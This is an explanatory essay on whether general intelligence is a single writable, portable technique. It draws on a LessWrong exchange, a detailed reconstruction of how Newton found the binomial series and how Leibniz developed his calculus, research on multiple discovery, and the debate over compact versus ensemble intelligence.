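# Whether high general intelligence is a single technique that could be written down and run on other hardware

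## The argument and what it claims

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many unrelated kinds of problem, from proving theorems to planning a voyage. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it rests on a single technique that might be written down and then followed by another person or even a slow machine. Otherwise, high intelligence may have no description much shorter than a description of the whole brain that shows it. A short exchange in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, put the question in terms of calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented independently in the seventeenth century.

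The exchange began with a post by Michael Vassar, *For progress to be by accumulation and not by random walk*, which defended reading old books. Vassar was answering a blogger who thought the original works of great thinkers were unhelpful in any discipline that can reliably measure its own progress. Vassar replied that such measures hardly ever exist, and that useful ways of working go out of fashion even in physics. He added that some never come into general use because the people who have them never adequately articulate them. His example was whatever techniques were used to invent calculus.

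He thought that if Newton had no technique and simply had a very high IQ (a score on mental tests, scaled so that the population average is 100), it would be an unexplained coincidence that two people arrived at calculus at about the same time and in the same part of the world, while nobody in China did, despite its far larger population over many centuries. So he advised reading Newton, much as a student of martial arts watches experts fight. Written descriptions are not enough to teach someone to fight, but watching experts adds something to practice under mediocre teachers.

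A commenter with the username komponisto replied that the appeal to IQ would explain nothing even without the comparison with China. The reply is only a few sentences long, and it breaks down into five steps:

1. Newton's brain, however gifted, worked by the ordinary laws of physics.
2. Calculus is far too improbable a thing for anyone to reach by chance.
3. Newton must therefore have had some general technique for doing things of that sort.
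4. He may have had no conscious access to it, yet somebody else may be able to state it in full generality, much as Newton himself gave a general form to methods that mathematicians already knew in special cases.
5. A high IQ probably amounts to little more than fast processing and plenty of memory, so the technique can also run on inferior hardware, less efficiently.

Komponisto treated it as certain that the technique exists, but only as possible that it could be stated. Other commenters criticized both the account of IQ and the idea that extra time can make up for a smaller memory, which together form the last step of the argument.

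### Four claims

The argument contains four claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first, lawfulness, is that an achievement came from a definite physical process and not from chance or magic. The second, generality, is that the same process would also produce achievements of very different kinds. The third, explicitness, is that someone could state the process as instructions for another person to follow. The fourth, portability, is that a different brain or machine could carry out the process, even if more slowly.

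A process can follow definite laws and still work on only one kind of problem. *General intelligence*, a reference article on LessWrong, gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that runs on ordinary computer chips but plans only over legal Go moves. The article adds that AlphaGo could never win by phoning its opponent at night to disrupt his sleep. Newton's process might have been similarly narrow.

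komponisto's argument depends mostly on its second step, and "not by chance" rules out less than it seems to. It rules out one person finding calculus by blind guessing, but not someone in a large group finding it by luck. Suppose that 10,000 scholars each follow a different hunch, and that each hunch has one chance in 10,000 of leading to something like calculus. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. A scholar who succeeded would have followed a definite series of steps, but would have had no better technique than the others and would probably fail at the next problem. The essayist and investor Paul Graham takes a similar view in *How to Do Great Work*. He remarks on how much luck there is in the biographies of people who did great work, and holds that no systematic procedure exists for finding out what to work on. He is writing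 more about choosing a problem than solving it, but choosing a problem that was ready to be solved is part of what needs explaining in Newton's case.

Small steps can also add up to a very improbable result without anyone having a technique for the whole. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) gave a simplified calculation about eyes, though for another purpose. He supposed that five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each occurred independently in a fifth of a population. Only (1/5)^5 of its members, or 1 in 3,125, would have a complete eye. Evolution nevertheless produced complete eyes in whole species, without foresight, because selection spreads each new part that already brings an advantage. Mathematics also accumulates, across people and generations. The coincidence that struck Vassar counts against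 a pure lottery, which would have favoured China, but a stock of earlier European results might explain it just as well as a shared technique would.

It is also somewhat unclear how general komponisto's "general technique" was supposed to be. It may only find the common rule behind scattered special cases in mathematics, or it may be a technique that would have served Newton equally well in optics, in law, or in running the Royal Mint. Only the second reading is a claim about general intelligence, and the improbability of calculus doesn't support it over the first.

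Even if the process is general, it may still be hard to write down. Yudkowsky argued that the foundations of the mind are closed to introspection. People can remember a birthday party, but nobody can remember their hippocampus (a brain structure involved in forming memories) encoding it. Komponisto agreed, but hoped that an outside observer could describe the process. Yudkowsky used a bicycle to illustrate why this is also difficult. Knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. Every physical process trivially has a complete description, particle by particle, but an explicit description must give instructions that a person could follow. For some processes, there may be no such instructions of a manageable length.

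A clear instruction does not guarantee that everyone can carry it out. Most people can easily follow the instruction "Find your cousin in this photograph." People with prosopagnosia understand it but fail because they cannot tell faces apart, although most of them can still tell objects apart. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer DragonGod describes the condition as evidence that the brain has separate machinery for faces. Thousands of smaller instructions about edges and distances could replace the request, but somebody would first have to work them out. In chess, a few lines of text can describe how to examine every sequence of moves to a given depth, and computers do this routinely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks human beings play chess badly because they lack the memory to do the same, as he said in a podcast interview covered in The Decoder's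 *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

### Procedures, hardware and learning

A procedure is a series of steps that leads from starting material to a result, and hardware is the physical system that carries out the steps. To multiply 47 by 86 using long multiplication, a schoolchild multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 80 to get 3,760, and adds the two to get 4,042. The hardware can be the child with pencil and paper or a computer with a ten-line program. They differ enormously in speed and in how often they make mistakes, but they get the same answer if neither makes one. Komponisto imagined a slower mind carrying out Newton's technique in the same way that the child carries out long multiplication.

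A child learns long multiplication by watching a teacher, trying an example, being corrected and trying again. This routine is also a procedure. It is a learning method, meaning a procedure that produces other procedures from experience. The child learns to spell and to swim by the same routine, though knowing long multiplication helps with neither. So a learning method can be general even when everything it produces is narrow.

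Komponisto's argument does not settle whether Newton's technique was something he had learned or the method by which he learned. If it was a set of mathematical habits built up from the books he read and the problems he practised on, instructions for it might be fairly short and of little use outside mathematics. A method of learning would be far more general, but someone who received the instructions for it would be no nearer to calculus until they had gone through something like Newton's education, which would also take longer on slower hardware.

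Several people interested in building intelligent machines have put their hopes in the learning method. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he guessed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child. Almost seventy years later, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) gave a reason for the same preference in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. He picked out two such methods, search and learning. On that view, somebody could write down the process that acquires an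 expert's knowledge, even though nobody will ever reduce the knowledge itself to a few simple principles.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, is a clear example. It used a single neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) and started without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it reached a superhuman level. Its designers could describe the learning method in a paper, but the learning produced a set of numbers that could only play Go. Go suits this method unusually well because the program can generate all its own practice and every game has a clear winner, advantages that a scholar in the 1660s did not have.

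### One technique or many

The next disagreement is between what DragonGod calls the compact and ensemble hypotheses. The compact hypothesis holds that one undivided procedure handles most real-world problems efficiently. The ensemble hypothesis holds that general ability comes from many specialised procedures working together, perhaps under a further procedure that selects, combines or creates them. Without the efficiency condition, the compact hypothesis would be trivially true, because random search eventually solves any problem with a finite number of candidate answers. But random search can be very slow. Finding one name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about half a million looks on average if names are checked in random order, and about twenty if the list is repeatedly halved.

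If general intelligence is compact, a mind that gets better at prediction in one field should also get better at it in most others, whereas if general intelligence is an ensemble, the mind has to learn each field separately.

DragonGod is openly uncertain but leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of evidence from the human brain, which has dedicated circuits for faces, objects, places and movement. Experience makes these circuits more specialised. Babies of six months tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano for years seem to develop dedicated circuits for those skills too. DragonGod also reports some evidence for the other side. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that different specialities rely on much the same learning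 machinery.

This evidence bears on what the brain ends up with much more than on how it got there. A commenter under DragonGod's post made nearly this point by distinguishing a mind that applies one process to everything, a mind that builds special processes as it needs them, and a mind with a fixed stock of them. The commenter thought humans both build new processes and rely on a fixed stock. DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly meant minds that build their processes. But an ensemble of that kind contains a general learning method, which komponisto could reasonably identify as the technique.

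DragonGod's other reason is mathematical. According to the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, every search method does equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose each box in a row may or may not hold a prize, and every arrangement is equally likely. A searcher then learns nothing about the unopened boxes from the opened ones, so no order of opening beats any other. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems to dismiss any intelligence that claims to cover everything computable. DragonGod acknowledges the usual answer, that real problems are not a fair sample of all possible ones. If prizes tend to sit side by side, a searcher does better by looking next to each prize found. The theorems therefore rule out a single technique for every conceivable problem,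 but komponisto needed only one for the problems this world contains. How much structure those problems share is an empirical question, which the theorems don't answer.

Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, argues for a single underlying principle in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, and supports the idea with two analogies. The first is that a computing system either is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any computation given enough time and memory, or is not, and the difference is one of kind. The second is that a few simple requirements on consistent reasoning under uncertainty are enough to fix the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly must follow them. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is also something a mind either has or lacks, and describes it as a "heuristics generator" that quickly finds good rules of thumb for acting in a new environment.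 Ruthenis reasons that any mind is smaller than the world around it and has to work with summaries. Each level of summary has its own rules, since a ball does not behave like the particles in it, and a mind cannot know beforehand what the next level will be like, so it needs the capacity to model anything. Ruthenis treats limits of memory as only a matter of quantity.

The analogies show that some subjects have sharp thresholds and uniquely correct methods, but not that intelligence is one of those subjects. Turing-completeness is also an awkward comparison, because any ordinary computer with no software on it is Turing-complete but not intelligent. The argument about summaries gives a good reason why a mind needs breadth, but an ensemble with a good learning method could supply that breadth too.

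LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about the same question in December 2025. LeCun called human generality an illusion. Hassabis answered, in posts quoted by The Decoder, that brains are approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that even if this were so, a brain with finite memory and time can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis's claim sets aside the limits that LeCun's depends on. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that "general" refers to a single quantity. They define general intelligence as the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment,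 and they see no principled way to weight these into one score.

Yudkowsky made the plainest statement against a single principle in 2002, when he wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles." He argued mainly from evolution, which adds whatever helps at the time, whether or not the resulting design is simple or general. He therefore expected the human mind to be a system of many parts that depend on one another. He blamed many of the failures of early AI research on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain all of intelligence.

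Yudkowsky later changed his emphasis. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a 2017 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, he took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a simple, well-chosen design can beat centuries of accumulated knowledge of a subject. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says Yudkowsky believes in a "core of general intelligence" that applies easily to a wide range of tasks. Ngo finds Yudkowsky's account of what separates humans from chimpanzees unconvincing. Yudkowsky's earlier and later positions are closer than they sound, since a good design can have many parts. *General intelligence* takes a similar middle position. Humans are better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, smithing and fighting with spears, and evolution did not equip them for each skill separately, so the skills must have some mental work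 in common. The article attributes the human advantage to bigger brains and an unknown number of new and improved algorithms.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, expects the number of techniques to be large. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argues that most of the value in innovation comes from many small gains and detailed practice, and only rarely from one big advance. If minds are like other products in this respect, Newton's ability would have depended on many techniques.

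## How Newton and Leibniz invented calculus

Calculus combines two calculations. One finds how steeply a curve rises at a given point, and the other finds the area beneath it. Each undoes the other, so anyone with an easy rule for slopes can use it backwards to find areas. By the 1660s mathematicians could already do both for many particular curves. Newton and Leibniz replaced these separate tricks with rules that work on almost any curve.

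Newton described part of his route to calculus because Leibniz had asked about it. In *Auszug aus einem Brief an Leibniz (bzw. Oldenburg)*, an excerpt from his reply of 24 October 1676, he explains how he found his first important theorem, the binomial series, as a student. The series turns expressions such as √(1 − x²) into infinite sums of powers of x, and finding the area under a curve is easy once its equation is in that form. When komponisto asked how Newton had done it, another commenter answered that his exact mental processes are lost to history.

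### From known areas to the circle

Newton had been reading the Oxford mathematician John Wallis, who tried to find the area of a circle by fitting it into a sequence of easier shapes. The top half of a circle of radius 1 is the curve y = √(1 − x²), which is the same as (1 − x²)^(1/2). Newton placed it among the curves y = (1 − x²)^(n/2), where n is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If n is even, the square root disappears. For n = 4 the curve is (1 − x²)², or 1 − 2x² + x⁴, and its area follows term by term from the rule that the area under x^k, measured from 0 to x, is x^(k+1)/(k+1). According to *Newton schools Leibniz on power series in the “Epistola Posterior”*, Wallis had guessed this rule from examples, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat had proved it, and any student of Newton's time could have known it. So Newton had every other area in the list:

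| n | Curve | Area from 0 to x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | x |
| 1 | (1 − x²)^(1/2), the circle | ? |
| 2 | 1 − x² | x − x³/3 |
| 3 | (1 − x²)^(3/2) | ? |
| 4 | (1 − x²)² | x − 2x³/3 + x⁵/5 |
| 5 | (1 − x²)^(5/2) | ? |
| 6 | (1 − x²)³ | x − 3x³/3 + 3x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 |

Newton first compared the second terms. In the known rows they are 0, 1, 2 and 3 times x³/3, which is an arithmetical progression. The circle comes halfway between 0 and 1, so its second term ought to be half of x³/3. The denominators run 1, 3, 5, 7 in every row, so he only needed the remaining numerators.

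In the known rows the numerators are 1, then 1, 1, then 1, 2, 1, then 1, 3, 3, 1. Newton recognised them as the digits of the powers of 11, which are 1, 11, 121, 1331 and 14641. (They are also the rows of Pascal's triangle.) He looked for a way to get a whole row from its second number, which he called m, and found that it is enough to keep multiplying by the terms of this sequence:

(m − 0)/1 × (m − 1)/2 × (m − 2)/3 × (m − 3)/4 × …

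For m = 4, the first factor gives 4. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 6, then by 2/3 gives 4, and then by 1/4 gives 1. The next factor is zero, so the row stops at 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, as it should.

For the circle he set m = 1/2. The first factor gives 1/2. The next factor is (1/2 − 1)/2, or −1/4, which makes the next number −1/8, and after that come 1/16 and −5/128. The row never ends, because subtracting whole numbers from 1/2 never gives zero. With the alternating signs of the known rows included, the area under the circle is

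x − (1/2)x³/3 − (1/8)x⁵/5 − (1/16)x⁷/7 − (5/128)x⁹/9 − …

At x = 1/2 these five terms add up to 0.478307, and the true area is 0.478306.

Newton then saw that he could get a series for the curve itself by leaving out the denominators 3, 5, 7 and so on, and lowering each power of x by one. That gives √(1 − x²) = 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − …, which he could test by squaring it. The x² terms add up to −x². The x⁴ terms are −1/4 from doubling −1/8 and +1/4 from squaring −1/2, so they cancel. All the later terms cancel too, leaving 1 − x². He ran a similar test on the series for the cube root. He also wondered whether he could work in reverse and extract the root of 1 − x² directly by ordinary arithmetic, as people do with numbers. This worked and gave him a second method.

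Newton called the squaring test a sure proof, but by modern standards it did not prove the general rule. Guicciardini (2016) writes in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton* that even the best mathematicians could not prove the rule rigorously until the nineteenth century.

### What the notebooks add

Newton was recalling work he had done almost twelve years earlier. He admitted that he would have forgotten it if he had not looked at some old notes a few weeks before writing. A 1699 memorandum of his, transcribed by The Newton Project, supports the date. Going through his Cambridge expenses, he found that shortly before Christmas 1664 he had bought Descartes's *Geometry* and a book by the Dutch mathematician Frans van Schooten, and borrowed Wallis's works. He concluded that he had found the series that winter.

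Some of the notes survive, and they are more detailed than the letter. Dennis uses them to reconstruct Newton's work of 1664 and 1665 in *Appendices to The Creation of Continuous Exponents*. Newton wanted, among other things, the area under the hyperbola y = 1/(1 + x), which he had failed to find by geometry. He made a table of the numerators in the areas under 1, 1 + x, (1 + x)² and so on, with one column for each power. Each entry was the sum of the entry to its left and the entry above that one. Newton used this rule backwards to fill in the column for the power −1, which is the hyperbola. In the second row, the entry for the power 0 is 0. It must equal the unknown entry to its left plus the 1 above that one, so the unknown entry is −1. The next rows give 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the area is x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 + …. In the summer of 1665, after the plague had forced him to leave Cambridge,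 he used this series to calculate an area to 52 figures.

The circle took more work. In the letter Newton went almost directly from the powers of 11 to the multiplication rule, but in the notes he did not yet have that rule, so he filled the gaps in his table one row at a time by solving small sets of equations. In effect he assumed that the numbers in each row follow the simplest formula that fits the known ones. The third row contains 0, 0 and 1 for the powers 0, 1 and 2. The simplest formula that fits them is m(m − 1)/2, which gives −1/8 at m = 1/2.

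Newton stopped simplifying his fractions when he noticed that this hid how they were built up. Unsimplified, the numbers for the circle were the running products of 1/2, −1/4, −3/6, −5/8 and so on, with the numerator falling by two each time and the denominator rising by two. To check whether the pattern was specific to halves, he worked out another table at intervals of one third and found the same pattern with steps of three. He wrote down the general rule only after this check.

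The commenter was too pessimistic. The notes preserve a failed approach and most of the intermediate results, and a patient schoolchild could repeat the arithmetic that connects them. That is good evidence for lawfulness. It also supports portability, at least for the calculations, which don't require an unusual brain once somebody has decided what to calculate. The notes contain much less about how Newton decided what to calculate next. He wrote that he "first chanced on these series" in this way. This is not quite what komponisto meant by chance, but Newton doesn't seem to have thought he was applying a technique for making discoveries.

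### Which of his moves were general

Newton treated a hard problem as one of a family that included easy ones. He found a pattern in the easy answers, extended it to cases where nobody had proved it, and checked the result by a different method. *Newton schools Leibniz on power series* draws similar lessons about problem solving, namely to change a problem that is too hard and to generalise one that is too specific. These methods resemble the heuristics that the mathematician George Pólya taught in the twentieth century.

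These moves work on more than circles. Dennis notes that Newton saw little difference between continuing a series and drawing a smooth curve through a set of measurements, and that he later published a method for fitting a curve to any finite set of points. But a short description of the moves leaves out the choices that made them succeed. For example, the circle belongs to infinitely many families of curves, and Newton had to choose one. If he had chosen √(1 − xⁿ), where the circle is the case n = 2, the areas for n = 3 and n = 4 would have given him nothing to work from, because they have no finite formula in ordinary functions.

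Newton didn't have to find the right family unaided, because Wallis had already used a similar one. Wallis worked with ratios between whole areas, so each shape gave him a single number. Newton let the right-hand edge of the area move, so each shape gave him a formula in x. The powers of x kept the contributions separate, and he could see the rows of Pascal's triangle in them. This small change to Wallis's method mattered more than anything in the general description.

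Extending a pattern beyond its proven range is also riskier than Newton's success suggests. The digits of the powers of 11 stop matching the numerators at the fifth power, 161051, because that row of numerators is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and 10 doesn't fit into a single digit. The values of a formula at whole numbers also don't determine the values between them. Adding sin(πm) to a formula changes nothing at any whole number m, but raises the value at m = 1/2 by 1. Guicciardini describes Newton's step to fractional powers as an act of faith in the universality of his formulas.

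Newton could trust that a pattern would hold because he could test it quickly. He could square a series in a few minutes, compare it with the result of long division, or use it to calculate π. Somebody who uses the same moves in law, or in running the Royal Mint, may wait years to find out whether a pattern holds, and even then may not be sure. So the letter is fairly good evidence that the technique can be written down, since readers can follow what Newton did and try something similar. It is much weaker evidence that the technique is general, because the moves depend on having many examples and a fast way to reject mistakes, and both are unusually easy to find in mathematics.

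### Tangents and their inverse

The binomial series dealt with areas, but Newton also needed slopes. His main source was Descartes, who had shown how to describe a curve by an equation and how to find the line at right angles to it, which also gives the tangent (the line that touches the curve at a point and has the same slope there). Guicciardini calls Descartes's method clumsy and says the Dutch mathematician Jan Hudde had a more promising one. Descartes also excluded "mechanical" curves, which have no equation of the kind he accepted, such as the cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. In 1665 Newton found tangents to such curves by treating them as the paths of moving points, a technique the French mathematician Gilles de Roberval already knew.

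Motion also gave him a general rule. Suppose that a point traces the curve y = x², moving sideways at speed p and upwards at speed q. In a very short moment, o, it moves sideways by po and upwards by qo. It is still on the curve, so

y + qo = (x + po)² = x² + 2xpo + p²o².

Since y = x², those two terms cancel. Dividing the rest by o leaves q = 2xp + p²o. Newton dropped the last term because it contains the tiny moment o. The slope of the curve is q/p, which is 2x. The same steps give a slope for any equation made up of powers of x and y, and the binomial series can turn many other equations into that form.

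Newton may have owed the idea of figures generated by motion to Isaac Barrow, the first Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. In a later account, published on The Newton Project's site, Newton said that Barrow was lecturing on this at the time and that the lectures "might" have led him to the subject. Guicciardini points out that Barrow's lectures already sketched the rule for slopes, and thinks it highly probable that Newton drew on them.

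Thinking about motion makes the link between slopes and areas almost obvious. In a graph of a falling stone's speed against time, the area under the curve is the distance the stone has fallen, and the height of the curve is the rate at which that distance is growing. The area under any curve likewise grows at a rate equal to the curve's height, so one can find the area by looking for a formula whose slope is the given curve. The slope of x³ is 3x², so the area under 3x² must be x³.

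Barrow and several others had proved versions of the inverse relation between slopes and areas as theorems about particular pairs of curves. According to Guicciardini, Newton and Leibniz's innovation was to use the relation immediately to save work. In 1665 and 1666 Newton calculated the slopes of increasingly complicated curves and listed them in tables. He could then read the tables in reverse to find areas.

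Newton later claimed precise dates for this work. In a manuscript of about 1716, quoted in The Grub Street Project's *Isaac Newton*, he dated his method of tangents to May 1665, his general method for slopes to November, and the start of the inverse method to May 1666. By then he was in a bitter quarrel with Leibniz over who had invented calculus first. Cambridge Digital Library's *Newton Papers* says that he seems to have squeezed the date onto his tract of October 1666 afterwards, but nobody seriously doubts that the work comes from the mid-1660s.

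Fermat had contributed to slopes as well as areas. He compared an expression at a value A with the same expression at A + E, where E is very small, and Barrow's rule for tangents uses the same idea. Infinite series also had an earlier model, in decimals. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (Błaszczyk, Katz and Sherry, 2012) quotes a passage from 1671 in which Newton compared the two. An endless decimal is a sum of tenths, hundredths, thousandths and so on, and an infinite series is a sum of multiples of powers of x. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin had popularised decimals in 1585, and Newton was amazed that almost nobody had thought of extending them to algebra.

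### Leibniz's sums and differences

Leibniz started from sequences of numbers. In 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the differences between neighbours are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They add up to 25, the last number minus the first, because everything between cancels out. The same method works on some infinite sums. The differences between neighbours in 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, so these must add up to 1. An encyclopedia entry on *Leibniz* reports that in the autumn of 1675 he and his friend Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus were still studying arrays of differences, including those of this "harmonic" sequence.

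Leibniz then applied the idea to curves. He imagined a curve as a polygon with a huge number of tiny sides and wrote down its height at each corner. The differences between neighbouring heights show how steeply the curve is rising. Adding up the heights, each multiplied by the tiny distance to the next, gives the area under it. Since sums and differences of numbers undo each other, finding areas and finding slopes must also undo each other. Newton had reached the same relation by thinking about speed.

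Leibniz linked the tiny differences to the tangent with what he called the characteristic triangle. Its sides are a very small step along the horizontal axis, the matching change in height, and the short piece of curve between them. However small it gets, it has the same shape as a large triangle drawn under the tangent, so dividing the change in height by the horizontal step gives the tangent's slope. Leibniz said the idea came to him suddenly while he was reading Blaise Pascal on the circle, and that Pascal had missed its importance.

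*The Birth of Calculus* (Kollerstrom, 2012) dates Leibniz's notes on the first ideas of his calculus to 25–29 October 1675. The notes include the ratio dy/dx, and on the 29th he first used the sign ∫, a long S for *summa*, or sum. He wrote them a year before Newton sent him the letter about the binomial series.

Leibniz's notation made some of the reasoning mechanical. Suppose a curve starts from zero and has height y, and a second curve's height at each point is y multiplied by the first curve's slope. Barrow proved with a geometrical construction that the area under the second curve is half the square of the first curve's final height. In Leibniz's notation the proof takes one line: ∫ y (dy/dx) dx = ∫ y dy = y²/2. The dx cancels as if dy/dx were an ordinary fraction, so the user needs no diagram and hardly any insight.

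*Barrow and Leibniz on the Fundamental Theorem of the Calculus* (2010) examines how much Leibniz owed to Barrow. Leibniz bought Barrow's lectures in London in 1673 and wrote notes in the margins between 1674 and 1676. He later insisted that the lectures had not helped him. The historians Dietrich Mahnke and Joseph Hofmann studied his manuscripts and believed him, but J. M. Child, who translated Barrow, did not. The 2010 article shows that a geometrical proof Leibniz published in 1693 closely resembles Barrow's proof of 1670. But a borrowed proof in 1693 would not mean that Leibniz had borrowed the method in 1675. Even on the most generous reading, though he worked independently of Newton, he relied on mathematicians they had both read.

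Stating Newton's technique in general form, as komponisto hoped someone would, is harder than generalising the old methods for slopes and areas. Newton and Leibniz had dozens of solved problems of the same kind, and they looked for what the solutions had in common. Someone trying to state the technique behind the invention of calculus has only two examples to compare, Newton's work and Leibniz's. Both men liked simple patterns and problems in families, but their main steps were otherwise quite different.

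### Why two people invented it

Vassar argued that one person's unusual biology can't easily explain why two people invented calculus at about the same time and place. Newton and Leibniz reached their main results about ten years apart, and other people came close to inventing it. According to Newton's account in The Newton Project's *History of the Method of Fluxions*, Nicolaus Mercator published a demonstration of an infinite series for the hyperbola in 1668, and the Scottish mathematician James Gregory soon followed with a geometrical demonstration. Gregory also published a proof of the relation between slopes and areas in 1668.

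Sociologists have long treated such cases as evidence that discoveries depend little on individuals. In *Are Inventions Inevitable*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They reasoned that the spread of natural ability in a population hardly changes over a few centuries, whereas the stock of earlier inventions keeps growing. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors, in a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes in *Convergence*.

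In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton extended the argument by proposing that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if the first publication had not led them to stop. He still saw a role for genius, arguing that a great scientist alone makes many discoveries that several lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them. In a follow-up, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

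But a discovery can be made more than once without having been close to inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared lists of repeated discoveries with a simple model of chance, in which many people each have a small probability of success. If 10,000 scholars each have one chance in 10,000 of inventing calculus, as in the earlier example, the expected number of inventors is one. Nobody succeeds about 37 percent of the time, exactly one person succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and two or more succeed about 26 percent of the time. Among the cases in which somebody invents it, two or more people do so about 42 percent of the time. If every possible invention had these odds, repeated inventions would be common, yet more than a third of possible inventions would never be made.

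The model fits Ogburn and Thomas's list fairly well. Of the list's 43 entries in astronomy and mathematics, 27 have two discoverers, 10 have three and 6 have more. If the expected number of discoverers per discovery is one, the model predicts about 30, 10 and 3. The fit is only suggestive, because the list depends on what historians recorded and how broadly they described each discovery. For example, calculus counts as one item, though Newton's version relied on motion and series and Leibniz's on differences and notation.

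Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery* that a list of examples also cannot show how often discoveries are duplicated. He reviewed studies that tried to count all the discoveries in a field. Two of them suggest that other researchers independently duplicate about 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers. For American patents, the figure is at most about 0.02 percent. If a project has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that somebody else will publish the same idea, it is more likely than not that nobody else will do so within twenty years. Clancy thinks duplication is relatively common for ideas that people can already see will be important. Calculus was surely one of those, since mathematicians all over Europe were working on tangents and areas.

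The chance model gives almost the same result when talent is very unequal, which also weakens Vassar's argument. Suppose that ten brilliant people each have a 5 percent chance of inventing calculus and 500 ordinary mathematicians each have one chance in 1,000. The expected number of inventors is still one, and the probability of two or more is still about 26 percent. So the existence of two inventors is very little evidence of whether they were exceptional.

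It is harder to explain by talent alone why both inventors were European. Suppose Europe had a fifth of the world's people with the necessary ability. If nothing else mattered, two independent inventors would both be European only one time in 25. But Vassar's comparison with China rules out biology only as a complete explanation. Newton's route relied on Wallis's areas and Descartes's equations, and an equally able person who had never seen either would have had to invent them first. Having many such people adds little to the chance that one of them finds the binomial series.

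Later history suggests that materials and training can matter this much. Clancy describes how mathematics in the United States and the Soviet Union diverged during the Cold War, when the two sides had limited contact. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted brilliant students for four decades, and Americans did far less work in some of its subjects than the size of their profession would suggest. After the barriers fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Nobody supposes that the Americans lacked talent. Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* reports a study of 127 generations of European history in which the availability of role models and political fragmentation both affected how many creative people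 later appeared.

A school like Kolmogorov's may pass on ways of working as well as theorems, and Vassar thought something similar had happened with calculus. Newton's case offers some support for this. He learned mainly from a small number of books, and historians are unsure how much contact he had with Barrow in those years. In one of those books, Wallis showed how he guessed at patterns and filled in gaps, and Newton learned to do the same. Vassar recommended something close to this when he told people to read Newton. But this technique cannot explain both inventions, since Leibniz reached calculus without the binomial series and mostly by other means. The two men shared a stock of solved problems, algebraic notation and a strong interest in finding general methods.

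Other people had these things too. Barrow knew how to find tangents and had proved that finding areas and finding slopes are inverse operations, but he left his results as geometric theorems instead of turning them into a general set of rules. Wallis had the right family of curves but missed the binomial pattern. Greater ability is an obvious possible reason Newton and Leibniz went further, though calling it "high IQ" would not explain what they did differently. Youth, free time and luck are other possible reasons. Gregory, who was getting results similar to Newton's, died at 36 in October 1675, the same month Leibniz first wrote the integral sign.

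## What IQ scores explain and what they leave out

In the comments under *For progress to be by accumulation and not by random walk*, another reader disputed Komponisto's claim that "high IQ" is a non-explanation. The reader argued that psychologists have confirmed by other means that IQ refers to something real, and that the explanation makes a prediction. Ability like Newton's should run in genetic families if it comes from biology, but in lines of teachers and students if it comes from a technique.

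Komponisto answered that the two of them wanted to explain different things. Given that somebody invented calculus, a high IQ explains quite well why Newton was one of its two inventors, but it explains much less well how anybody could have invented it. Knowing that Newton was clever would not help someone program a computer to invent calculus.

Suppose two computers run the same chess program, and one has a chip twice as fast. The faster computer usually wins because of its chip. But neither could play without the program, which is what Komponisto was asking about, and you can't learn how the program chooses a move by comparing the chips.

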